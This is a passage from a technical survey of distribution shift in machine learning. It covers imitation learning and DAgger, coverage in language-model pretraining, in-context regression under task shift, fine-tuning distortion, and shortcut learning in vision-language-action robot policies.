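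This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, where longer chunks helped even though the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 demonstrations, so their clones may have made larger errors to begin with. Their expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs can make the recorded actions depend on more than the current state. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right.

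Studies also disagree about how well policies conditioned on history perform. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on a full history usually perform very poorly, and they attribute this to the extra data needed to learn from so many possible histories. They had 50 demonstrations per task in LIBERO, while Zeng and colleagues used at least 200 per task and a modified network, so both findings may be correct for their amount of data.

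The theorem on chunking is consistent with the experiments on memory. It shows that chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in a stable system, which can be true even if most robots in use have a different problem. A robot that fails because its demonstrators paused may need a longer history, which lets it keep reacting to surprises. If a robot instead fails because it overreacts to its own small errors, longer chunks or noisy demonstrations are more likely to help.

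### Whether to ask the expert again

The claim that repeated interaction with the expert is unnecessary looks weaker in plasma control. Xia, Li and Mou (2026), in *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas*, study a one-dimensional simulation of a plasma, a gas of charged particles like the fuel in a fusion reactor. Small waves can grow until the plasma becomes turbulent. The expert is a formula that uses the positions and velocities of all the particles to cancel the plasma's own electric field. In the experiments, the clone receives only the density at four points over the last 50 time steps.

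Xia and colleagues first prove that a small on-expert error does not guarantee that a clone will work when it runs by itself. In their construction, the demonstrations contain one unstable wave. The clone cancels that wave perfectly but does nothing to counter a second one, and adds a tiny constant force $\epsilon$ along it. The clone's on-expert error is only $\epsilon^2$, but when it runs by itself, the second wave's electric field grows roughly like $\epsilon e^{0.257t}$, doubling every 2.7 time units until it is large.

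The guarantee is better if the error is small on the clone's own runs, which DAgger tries to achieve. With high probability, the electric field is then at most

$$C_1e^{-C_2t}+C_1\sqrt{\epsilon'}\,(1+t)^9,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is proportional to the square root of the clone's total squared error on its own runs. The bound holds up to a time that increases as $\epsilon'$ falls. This is polynomial growth instead of exponential growth, but a ninth power is not much comfort. At $t=10$, the factor $(1+t)^9$ is already more than two billion.

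Neither theorem rules out noisy demonstrations as an alternative. Noise would excite the second wave, the expert would cancel it, and the clone's failure to cancel it would raise its training error. The stronger evidence for DAgger comes from an experiment by Xia and colleagues, who gave each method 1,200 training runs and the same network. They tested the clones from 60 starting conditions and counted control as lost once the electric energy reached 1.

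| Training data | Median energy at $t=60$ | Mean time until control was lost (at most 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 ordinary expert runs | 0.750 | 61.3 |
| 400 ordinary runs, 800 with noise | 0.624 | 61.4 |
| 400 ordinary runs, 800 from DAgger | 0.034 | 74.8 |

The noisy runs brought little improvement, even though they had clean labels, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. One round of DAgger reduced the median energy by about 95% compared with the noisy runs, although the expert kept it near $4\times10^{-7}$. A second round did not help further.

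This is a fair warning against treating noise as a general substitute for interaction, but it doesn't refute the noise theorem. The theorem assumes that the clone observes the full state and that two runs under the expert's control converge. In the plasma, the four density sensors miss most of the state. The electric field decays under the expert, but differences between two runs persist as increasingly fine structure in the particles' velocities. The noise was also weak, at 0.2% of the usual variation in the expert's control signal, whereas under the theorem the best noise level is the largest that smoothness allows. Xia and colleagues report only this one level, so stronger noise might have reduced the gap.

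DAgger has a drawback that the table does not show. To collect its data, Xia and colleagues let the partly trained clone choose 60% of the actions, and they cut off runs in which the energy rose too far. In a simulator, a bad run wastes only computing time. In a real reactor, the clone could cause the disruption it is supposed to prevent. With noisy demonstrations, the expert stays in control throughout.

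## What pretraining contributes: coverage and in-context learning

Noisy demonstrations and DAgger both help by adding states that the expert's ordinary runs leave out. Broad pretraining can similarly widen the range of responses a language model can produce. A model has good coverage if it gives enough probability to the good responses that a later task needs. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies when next-token prediction leads to good coverage and why the usual training loss is a poor guide to coverage.

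### Two models with the same loss

Suppose each prompt has exactly one right answer, and two models have the same average logarithmic loss, 0.69. Model A assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt. Model B assigns it a probability of 1 on 93% of prompts, but only 1 in 20,000 on the other 7%. With one attempt per prompt, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 93%. With ten attempts, A produces the right answer at least once on 99.9% of prompts, while B stays at 93%. With 300 attempts, B reaches only 93.1%.

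This procedure, drawing $N$ responses and keeping the best one, is best-of-N sampling. To predict how well it will work, Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the distribution behind the training responses and $\hat\pi$ is the model. It is the share of responses from $\pi_D$ that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. Despite the name, a low value is good. For $N=10$, it is 0 for model A and 7% for model B.

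The KL divergence between $\pi_D$ and the model is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and the log loss exceeds it by a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Many small shortfalls can produce the same average as a few enormous ones, but best-of-N sampling can make up for only the small ones.

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ independent samples is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With $N=300$, this is about 0.95 for $p=0.01$ and 0.0003 for $p=10^{-6}$.

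Chen and colleagues also give a general version, in which $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ measures the model's coverage of responses from any chosen reference policy for a task. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M\le\tfrac12$ and $N\ge2M\ln(1/\epsilon)$, the success rate of best-of-N is at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\epsilon$ below the reference policy's. For example, 300 samples are enough for $M=50$ and $\epsilon=0.05$. Conversely, for any model and any $N\ge2$, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference policy by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Without further knowledge of the task, good coverage is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

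### Why divergence grows with length and coverage need not

The KL divergence for a whole response is a sum over its tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token gives 10 for a response of 1,000 tokens. One can still derive a limit on coverage from this, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\ln N-1},$$

but the limit is useless in practice. To guarantee a coverage profile of at most 5% from a divergence of 10, $N$ would have to be about $10^{87}$.

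A better training method can't always prevent the growth. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with one adjustable parameter. For every method that picks a model from this class after seeing $n$ responses of length $H$, some data distribution in the class leads to a divergence of at least $H/(4n)$ with probability at least one quarter.

Some prompts are too rare to appear in the training data, and the model may be wrong at every token when responding to them. The KL divergence adds up all of these errors. The coverage profile counts each response only once, however unlikely the model makes it, so these prompts add at most their own small probability.

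For a model that minimises the log loss exactly, Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $N\ge8$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le C\left[\frac{1}{\ln N}\inf_{\epsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\ln\mathcal N(\epsilon)}{n}+\epsilon\right\}+\frac{\ln\mathcal N(c\ln N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right].$$

Here $C$ and $c$ are constants, and $\mathcal N(\epsilon)$ measures the richness of the model class. It is the number of representative models needed for every model in the class to match one of them to within $\epsilon$ on the log-probability of every response. The length $H$ does not appear explicitly, although longer responses may need a richer class. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second depends on coarser differences between models.

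The proof uses the fact that making a training response at least $N$ times too unlikely lowers a model's log-likelihood on that response by at least $\ln N$. A model with poor coverage loses at least this much on many training responses, and with high probability its gains on the others are too small to compensate, so training would have produced a different model.

The bound by Foster and colleagues for behaviour cloning already implies a weaker result of this kind. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, at most about 4% of the expert's runs are at least 300 times less likely under the clone than under the expert. The new theorem shows that this share can fall further as the number of samples grows.

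Both results assume that the model class contains the data distribution and that training finds the exact minimum. Real language models are usually trained in small steps of stochastic gradient descent and see most of their data only once. For a simplified model with fixed features, Chen and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the coverage profile can still be of order $H/(T\ln N)$, which again depends on the length $H$. Normalising the size of each gradient removes this dependence. They suspect that Adam, the optimiser most developers use, has a similar advantage, but have not proved it.

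Their experiment on length trained small transformers to find paths through layered graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half of the layers contained a fork, and the training paths followed a rule too hard for the model to learn from its data. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the coverage profile levelled off at about the same value for all three lengths. A model that guesses at the forks would be expected to show this pattern, because each additional fork raises the divergence by $\ln2$ on the hard graphs, but those graphs never make up more than 5% of the data. The researchers built this structure into the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary text resembles it.

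### What sampling cannot recover

If the right answer has a probability of $10^{-12}$, it takes about three trillion samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. The kind of reinforcement learning that Panaganti and colleagues used has a similar limitation, because it can reinforce a correct solution only after the model has produced one. However, Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

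The training data must also cover the task. If $\pi_D$ produces a correct response only 10% of the time, correct responses can be ten times more likely under a policy that always answers correctly than under $\pi_D$. The model's coverage of that policy can then be ten times worse than its coverage of the data, even with ten times as many samples.

Sampling also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are right, and a checker accepts every right response and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted responses are then wrong, and drawing more samples does not change that proportion. A proof checker or a thorough set of program tests rarely accepts a wrong answer, but many tasks have neither.

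### Three kinds of shift in linear regression

Examples in the prompt can make the right answer more likely without further training. Researchers often study this in-context learning with regression problems, where they know the correct output. A prompt contains pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ with

$$y_i=w^\top x_i+\text{noise},$$

followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. The weight vector $w$ is the task. It stays the same within a prompt and changes from one prompt to the next, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

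Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, use this setting to distinguish shifts in the inputs, the tasks and the noise. They analyse a single attention layer with a simplified form of softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. They set the layer's parameters to approximate the best linear estimator for the pretraining distribution, then ask whether those parameters would have to change after a shift.

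A change in the variance of the inputs harms the layer's predictions, but a change in their mean doesn't, because the layer works with deviations from the average. With many examples, the layer in effect averages the products $x_iy_i$ and divides by the input variance from pretraining. If the variance in use is $a$ times the pretraining variance, the average is also multiplied by $a$, so the layer estimates $aw$ instead of $w$. For $a=4$, its predictions are four times too large, and apart from noise their squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. More examples don't help, because the layer still divides by the pretraining variance.

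Shifts in the tasks or the noise matter mainly when the prompt contains few examples. The best estimate then depends on which tasks and noise levels are typical, and these may differ from those in the pretraining data. As the number of examples grows, they outweigh what the model learned about typical tasks and noise during pretraining.

Demir and Doğan propose correcting for shifts by dividing the attention scores by a temperature. In their model, the best temperature approaches $a$ as the prompt gets longer, which exactly cancels the error in the example above. They also tested the idea on Llama2-7B, a 2023 language model, using science questions with some wrong answers among the examples. Choosing a better temperature improved its accuracy, although the wrong answers are label noise, which is a different shift from a change in input variance.

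### Tasks outside the pretraining range

Their analysis starts from a layer whose parameters already implement a regression method. A real transformer has to learn such a method from its pretraining tasks, and the method it learns may work only for those tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this with tasks defined by vectors $w$ of length 1 in ten dimensions. The pretraining tasks all lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, forming a cap on a sphere. They trained 12 models, with $\phi$ from 15° to 180°, and tested each on tasks from the whole sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

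Models with $\phi$ below about 120° did well on new tasks inside their cap but worse on tasks outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low everywhere, even for tasks pointing almost opposite to the centre of the cap. With noisy labels, the change came at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a cap extending 120° from its centre contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, and a cap of 135° contains 99%. Pretraining therefore had to include most possible tasks before the models could handle the rest. The models still extrapolated, however. A task at 175° from the centre is 55° away from the nearest task in a 120° cap. Using that nearest task would give a squared error of about 0.85, while always answering zero would give 1.

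An ideal Bayesian predictor that knew the pretraining distribution would do badly outside the cap, because it would assign zero probability to tasks there whatever examples it was given. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers generalised further because they had not learned this ideal predictor. Within their own cap, the narrow models did benefit from specialisation, beating least squares when the prompt contained few examples, whereas the broad models performed much like least squares.

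The number of distinct tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks and failed on all others. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could solve new tasks from that cap, but only those trained on many tasks from a wide cap could solve tasks from the whole sphere.

### A guarantee for a changed mix of tasks

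*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that pretraining can protect against some shifts in the task distribution. The pretraining tasks vary in difficulty; for example, a smooth function is easier to learn from a few points than a jagged one. In this setting, a sufficiently large transformer, pretrained on enough tasks, learns each new task from its prompt at the best possible rate for that task's difficulty, without being given the difficulty. Even a method given the distribution of test tasks could not achieve a faster rate.

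Let $\pi$ be the distribution of pretraining tasks and $\mu$ the distribution of tasks in use. Let $g_\pi$ be the ideal Bayesian prediction for $\pi$, and let $\mathcal E$ be the transformer's excess error over $g_\pi$ on pretraining tasks. If the true average output for each input always lies between $-R$ and $R$, the transformer's excess error in use is at most

$$4R\sqrt{\bigl(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\bigr)\,\mathcal E}\;+\;2\,\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(g_\pi-\text{true average output})^2\bigr].$$

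The quantity $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$ is the squared density ratio between the two task distributions, averaged over pretraining tasks. Suppose a family of tasks made up 1% of pretraining but makes up all of the tasks in use. The ratio is 100 for that family and 0 for all others, so the average is $0.01\times100^2=100$. With $R=1$, keeping the first term below 0.1 then requires $\mathcal E$ below about 0.000006. A larger model and more pretraining tasks can reduce $\mathcal E$. The remaining term measures how well even the ideal Bayesian predictor can learn the task from the prompt.

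Like guarantees over f-divergence sets, the theorem covers shifts that make familiar kinds of task much more common, but not shifts to tasks outside the range of pretraining, for which $\chi^2$ is infinite. It therefore can't explain why Goddard and colleagues' models succeeded on tasks outside their caps. Ma and colleagues' argument requires the transformer to be close to $g_\pi$, but a transformer that matched $g_\pi$ exactly would have failed on those tasks.

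### Near-perfect models that fail on larger numbers

A transformer can match classical methods on its pretraining distribution without having learned a general method. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials of degree 1 to 6 with noiseless labels. In training, inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. The researchers then tested the models on the same input range but a wider range of coefficients. Enough examples determine the polynomial exactly, so least squares makes no error however large the coefficients are.

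The table gives the mean squared error for polynomials of degree 1 (straight lines). Kernel ridge regression is a classical method that fits a curve to the examples in the prompt. The last column follows from the distributions of the inputs and coefficients.

| Range of coefficients | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression, polynomial kernel | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.000022 | 0.44 |
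| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.000094 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.00021 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.00067 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 | 44.4 |

Doubling the range raised the transformer's error more than 4,000-fold. The error was still only 2% of what always answering zero would give, so the jump partly reflects how accurate the model was to begin with. At ten times the range, the error was 61% of that baseline. Naim and colleagues tried longer training, wider training ranges, different encodings of the numbers, and rescaling the labels in each prompt to a common size. These changed the error levels but not the pattern of failure.

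They propose two architectural causes. One is the normalisation step just before the output layer, which limits the size of the final hidden vector. Because the output layer is continuous, this also limits the size of the predictions, whatever examples are in the prompt. The lines and curves in the tests have no such limit when inputs or coefficients can be arbitrarily large.

The other proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few examples. If the highest attention score exceeds all others by at least $\Delta$, every other position gets at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the top one. With 40 positions and $\Delta=5$, the top position gets at least 79% of the weight. Naim and colleagues measured the effective number of positions as $1/\sum_ja_j^2$, where $a_j$ is the weight on position $j$. When the range of the new input widened from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-9, 9]$, this number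 fell to about 1.8 in the first layer.

Neither cause fully explains the failure. A model trained without the final normalisation did no better overall, with an error of 0.025 at twice the range and 35.98 at ten times the range. Models trained with flatter attention or other attention rules also failed. The attention measurements are only indirect evidence about the errors in the table, because they were made with larger inputs, while the table shows the effect of larger coefficients.

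Another test shows more directly that the models had not learned a general regression method. Naim and colleagues multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor. Least-squares predictions grow by that factor too, but the transformers' predictions grew much less, with or without the final normalisation.

### Which assumptions explain the difference

The positive theorem is consistent with the models' failures. When the coefficients of a line range from −2 to 2, three quarters of the lines have at least one coefficient outside the pretraining range, so $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound by Ma and colleagues does not apply. If the range shrank to −0.5 to 0.5, $\chi^2+1$ would be 4. Ma and colleagues also assume that the true average outputs never exceed $R$, and they cut off their transformer's predictions at that limit. The ceiling on predictions that hurts the models of Naim and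 colleagues is therefore harmless in the setting of Ma and colleagues.

The cap experiment changed the direction of $w$ but kept its length fixed. When Goddard and colleagues also varied the length, models trained on caps of at least about 45° generalised to shorter vectors. This result and the failures on larger coefficients suggest that a transformer can learn to handle new combinations of familiar magnitudes more easily than new magnitudes.

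Architecture explains why the linear analysis is more optimistic about shifts in tasks. In Demir and Doğan's layer, the prediction is proportional to the labels if the pretraining tasks average out to zero, so larger coefficients cause no special difficulty. A deep transformer does not necessarily have this property. The temperature correction also works in their model because it rescales the prediction directly. Naim and colleagues found that changing the temperature of a trained 12-layer transformer did not fix the failure, and that strong flattening increased the error at large shifts.

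These regression models are small compared with current language models, and nearly all of the evidence comes from synthetic data. A large language model has seen numbers of many sizes and may be able to run a regression program. The results are more relevant to small transformers that people use in place of a fitted model, for example to make predictions from tabular data. Testing these transformers on data from the pretraining distribution would not reveal the problem.

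### Fine-tuning can undo part of the gain

Unlike in-context learning, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which may damage abilities that the fine-tuning data do not test. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues described one way this happens in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They found that training all the weights could give higher accuracy on the source data than training only the last layer, but lower accuracy under large shifts.

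A model with three weights shows the mechanism. Let its prediction be $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, and let the correct output be $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already found good features, $b_1=b_2=1$, so only the last layer's weight $v$ still has to be learned. Suppose $x_2$ is always zero in the fine-tuning data. Training $v$ alone gives $v=1$, which is correct for every input. If gradient descent instead starts from $v=0$ and adjusts all three weights in small steps, it raises $b_1$ along with $v$ and stops at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. Their product is 1, so the model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the model's response to $x_2$ is 21% too weak.

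Kumar and colleagues therefore recommended training the last layer first and then all the weights. In this example, the second stage would change nothing, because the error is already zero. In a real network, training the last layer alone rarely fits the data perfectly, so the features still change in the second stage, but the largest errors, which occur early in training, no longer distort them.

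Miller and colleagues found effective robustness in some models used without fine-tuning, which is consistent with this concern, although their comparison varies the models as well as the training.

Fine-tuning can also reduce coverage while the training loss improves. In another graph experiment, Chen and colleagues pretrained a transformer on three kinds of graph and fine-tuned it on a 90/10 mix of two of them. The two kinds required opposite choices at each fork, and the model could not learn to tell them apart. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile was best partway through and then worsened.

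An idealised calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives each of the two candidate paths a probability of 0.5 midway through training. By the end, it has learned how often each path is needed and gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and the success rate for a single attempt rises from 50% to 82%. But the success rate for eight attempts falls from 99.6% to 95.7%, because the model now rarely tries the path that the less common graphs need.

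A developer who plans to draw many samples, or to continue with reinforcement learning, may therefore prefer an earlier checkpoint. Chen and colleagues propose choosing it by a tournament that compares each checkpoint with every other one. Each comparison counts the held-out responses to which the other checkpoint assigns at least $N$ times as much probability, and the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest wins. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this way were better for best-of-N sampling than those chosen for the lowest KL divergence. The tournament can only choose among saved checkpoints, so it can't restore coverage that all of them have lost.

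## Shortcuts: models that fit the training data for the wrong reasons

Many different rules can fit the same training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, which researchers call underspecification. These rules have the same training error, so the one the model learns depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. If the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right output in training but not in use, it can look perfect until the feature stops predicting the right output.

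### Two features and one training error

Suppose a robot must put parcels in the left or right bin. Let the correct output $y$ be 1 for left and −1 for right. The instruction provides one feature, $x_1=y$. By coincidence, people recorded all the left-bin demonstrations by day and all the right-bin demonstrations at night, so image brightness provides a second feature, $x_2=3y$. The second feature is larger because the time of day changes the robot's input more than one word does. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and training minimises the squared error, which is zero for every pair of weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$.

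| Rule | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output for "left" by day | Output for "left" at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brightness only | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 |

Gradient descent changes the two weights in proportion to the size of their features, so the trained model relies mostly on brightness. The robot picks the wrong bin whenever the instruction and the brightness indicate different bins. The change in conditions is pure covariate shift, but the density ratio is infinite for left-bin orders at night because the training data contain none.

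A few counterexamples remove the shortcut only slowly. If instruction and brightness disagree in 1% of the demonstrations, only the rule that uses the instruction alone still has zero error. But the learned shortcut's average squared error is only about 0.03, and gradient descent removes this error nearly 280 times more slowly than it learned the shortcut, so the shortcut remains if training stops early.

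### Failing at the task or doing the wrong one

After a distribution shift, a robot may lose competence and miss the object it is trying to grasp. It may also move as skilfully as before but pursue the wrong goal, such as putting a parcel in the wrong bin, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, but goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot because the robot still moves smoothly, and it can do more damage.

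*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example, an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, reaching the end had earned the same reward as reaching the coin.

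*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in a VLA. In the simulated training data, one group of tasks appeared only from cameras on the left and another only from cameras on the right. When the researchers swapped the views, an ordinary VLA never completed the task it was told to do. Instead, it usually carried out the task paired with that view in training. Its shortcut degree, which measures how often a policy does this, was 0.73.

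In a repeat of the test on a real arm, viewpoints were paired with the colour of the target object instead. When the pairs were swapped, the ordinary VLA followed the command 29.7% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 47.2%.

### Seven changes to a familiar benchmark

Kim and colleagues deliberately introduced these correlations. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested publicly available VLAs trained on ordinary demonstrations. They changed one thing at a time in the simulated LIBERO tasks: the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise, or the object layout. The table gives success rates in percent.

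| Policy | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
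| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Success on the standard tasks does not reliably predict success under the other conditions in the table. $\pi_0$ beats $\pi_0$-FAST by 9 points on the standard tasks but trails it by 51 points when the camera moves, so these policies do not follow the kind of linear trend that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers.

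Some of the new viewpoints were up to 75 degrees from the original, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A policy can fail at such angles because it cannot locate objects, even if it has not learned a shortcut. The layout tests are better evidence for shortcuts. Several policies succeeded almost as often when extra objects were added to the table, but much less often when the target object was moved. This suggests that they had learned where the target usually is instead of what it looks like.

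Newer policies do much better, and the near-total failures of 2025 are no longer typical. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard runs and, without further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 changed tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on standard tasks and 87.8% on changed ones for a world action model, which learns to predict future images as well as actions. This model was fine-tuned on the official demonstrations. $\pi_{0.5}$ came second in that comparison with 85.7%. ΔWAM still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements.

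### Policies that do not need the instruction

New wording reduced success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To find out why, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to fetch the original object.

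Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this to the way people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in one scene, so the picture alone is enough to predict the instruction. Let $v$ be the picture, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that instruction and action share, beyond what the picture already provides, has the limit

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v),$$

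where $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction once the picture is known. If two instructions are equally common in a scene, the limit is 1 bit. If one of them accounts for 99% of the demonstrations, it is only 0.08 bits, and the policy has little to gain from learning to use the instruction.

Lian and colleagues then trained VLAs without any instructions. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, where each scene has only one task, these policies succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for policies with instructions. In the fourth group, several tasks share the same objects in the same places, and the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. So VLAs can learn to use language when the data require it.

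Lian and colleagues also trained on two large sets of recordings from real robots. The policy without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. They consider these losses comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the full model succeeded 55.2% of the time. The experiment shows that a shortcut fits these data fairly well, but it doesn't show how much the full model relies on it.

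A policy can also react to its instruction without understanding it. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained $\pi_{0.5}$ and ACT, a smaller policy without robot pretraining, on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks. They ran each policy 200 times for each combination of task and change. Paraphrasing the instruction made almost no difference to ACT, which probably doesn't use the instruction. The two-armed version of $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 64% of its success after a paraphrase, 72% with no instruction, 88% with the instruction for another task and 91% with random words. It clearly used the text but depended heavily on the exact wording.

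Visual changes reversed the ranking. Success fell by about 29% on average for ACT, and by 8% (one arm) and 10% (two arms) for $\pi_{0.5}$. Morgan and colleagues suspect that $\pi_{0.5}$ benefits from its pretraining and its larger vision network. But its success rate could also fall less, because on the unchanged tasks it averaged only 21.2% with one arm and 12.6% with two, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. Both models did poorly when the objects started in random positions.

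Morgan and colleagues repeated five of the tasks on a real arm, using only ACT and running 20 trials per condition. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones ($R^2=0.49$). Relative to each task's normal success rate, simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. A simulator like this one may therefore be accurate enough to show which changes do the most harm, but not to predict how often a robot will succeed.

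### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut fails. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions, and its overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Because the policy had trained on these changes, the gain is weak evidence of how it would handle changes missing from the training data.

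Another approach is to make the policy's internal features invariant, meaning that they stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Ideally, they would represent only the causes of the right action. Finding these causes often takes an intervention, as with the gene data of Kostin and colleagues. Kim and colleagues take one stretch of a recording and change its viewpoint, background, camera settings or image quality, none of which affects the right action.

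Two encoders train on such pairs. One learns to give the same code to the same motion under different visual conditions, and the other learns a code for the visual conditions. Another loss term discourages correlation between the two codes. The VLA then learns to predict the motion code of the next few frames. It chooses its actions using that prediction and features of the current image, which are trained to contain as little information about the visual conditions as possible.

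In the test with swapped views, this raised success from 0 to 58% and lowered the shortcut degree from 0.73 to 0.05. A version that predicted the future with an ordinary video encoder still never succeeded and had a shortcut degree of 0.65, so predicting the future is not enough by itself. On the real arm, the full method followed 80.2% of commands, with a shortcut degree of zero. A version that predicted the code of the present instead did about as well, at 83.3%, so the invariance seems to account for most of the improvement.

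The method also raised the real arm's success rate under ordinary visual changes. The rate rose from 48.3% to 83.8% under changes like those in the encoder's training, and from 64.0% to 82.0% with moving backgrounds, cast shadows and foreground clutter, which the encoder had not trained on.

On the four visual categories of LIBERO-Plus, the method averaged 69.1% success, against 38.2% for the same policy trained on the same altered pictures without the invariance. Kim and colleagues compared it only with policies that lack a wrist camera, the best of which reached 57.7%. In the original LIBERO-Plus results, OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera averages 78.6% on the same categories. A second camera may be a simpler way to handle visual noise and new viewpoints, but it would not necessarily prevent a shortcut based on something both cameras can see.

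Someone also has to decide in advance what is irrelevant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background can be irrelevant in one task and important in another, and that their method does not address shortcuts based on starting states, object layouts or the wording of instructions.

### Classifiers that have to explain the whole input

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use generative classifiers to avoid shortcuts without needing a list of irrelevant features. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given the input, $p(y\mid x)$. Once a shortcut gives the right label for most examples, its loss on those examples is close to zero and it can learn little more from them. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the whole input given the label, and picks the label with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. It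 has to model every feature of the input, so a shortcut alone never makes the loss small.

The table shows accuracy in percent on data like the training data and on either shifted data or the group of examples where the classifier does worst. All models started from random weights.

| Task | Ordinary data: standard / generative | Shifted data or worst group: standard / generative |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds, background as shortcut | 88.8 / 96.8 | 32.2 / 79.4 |
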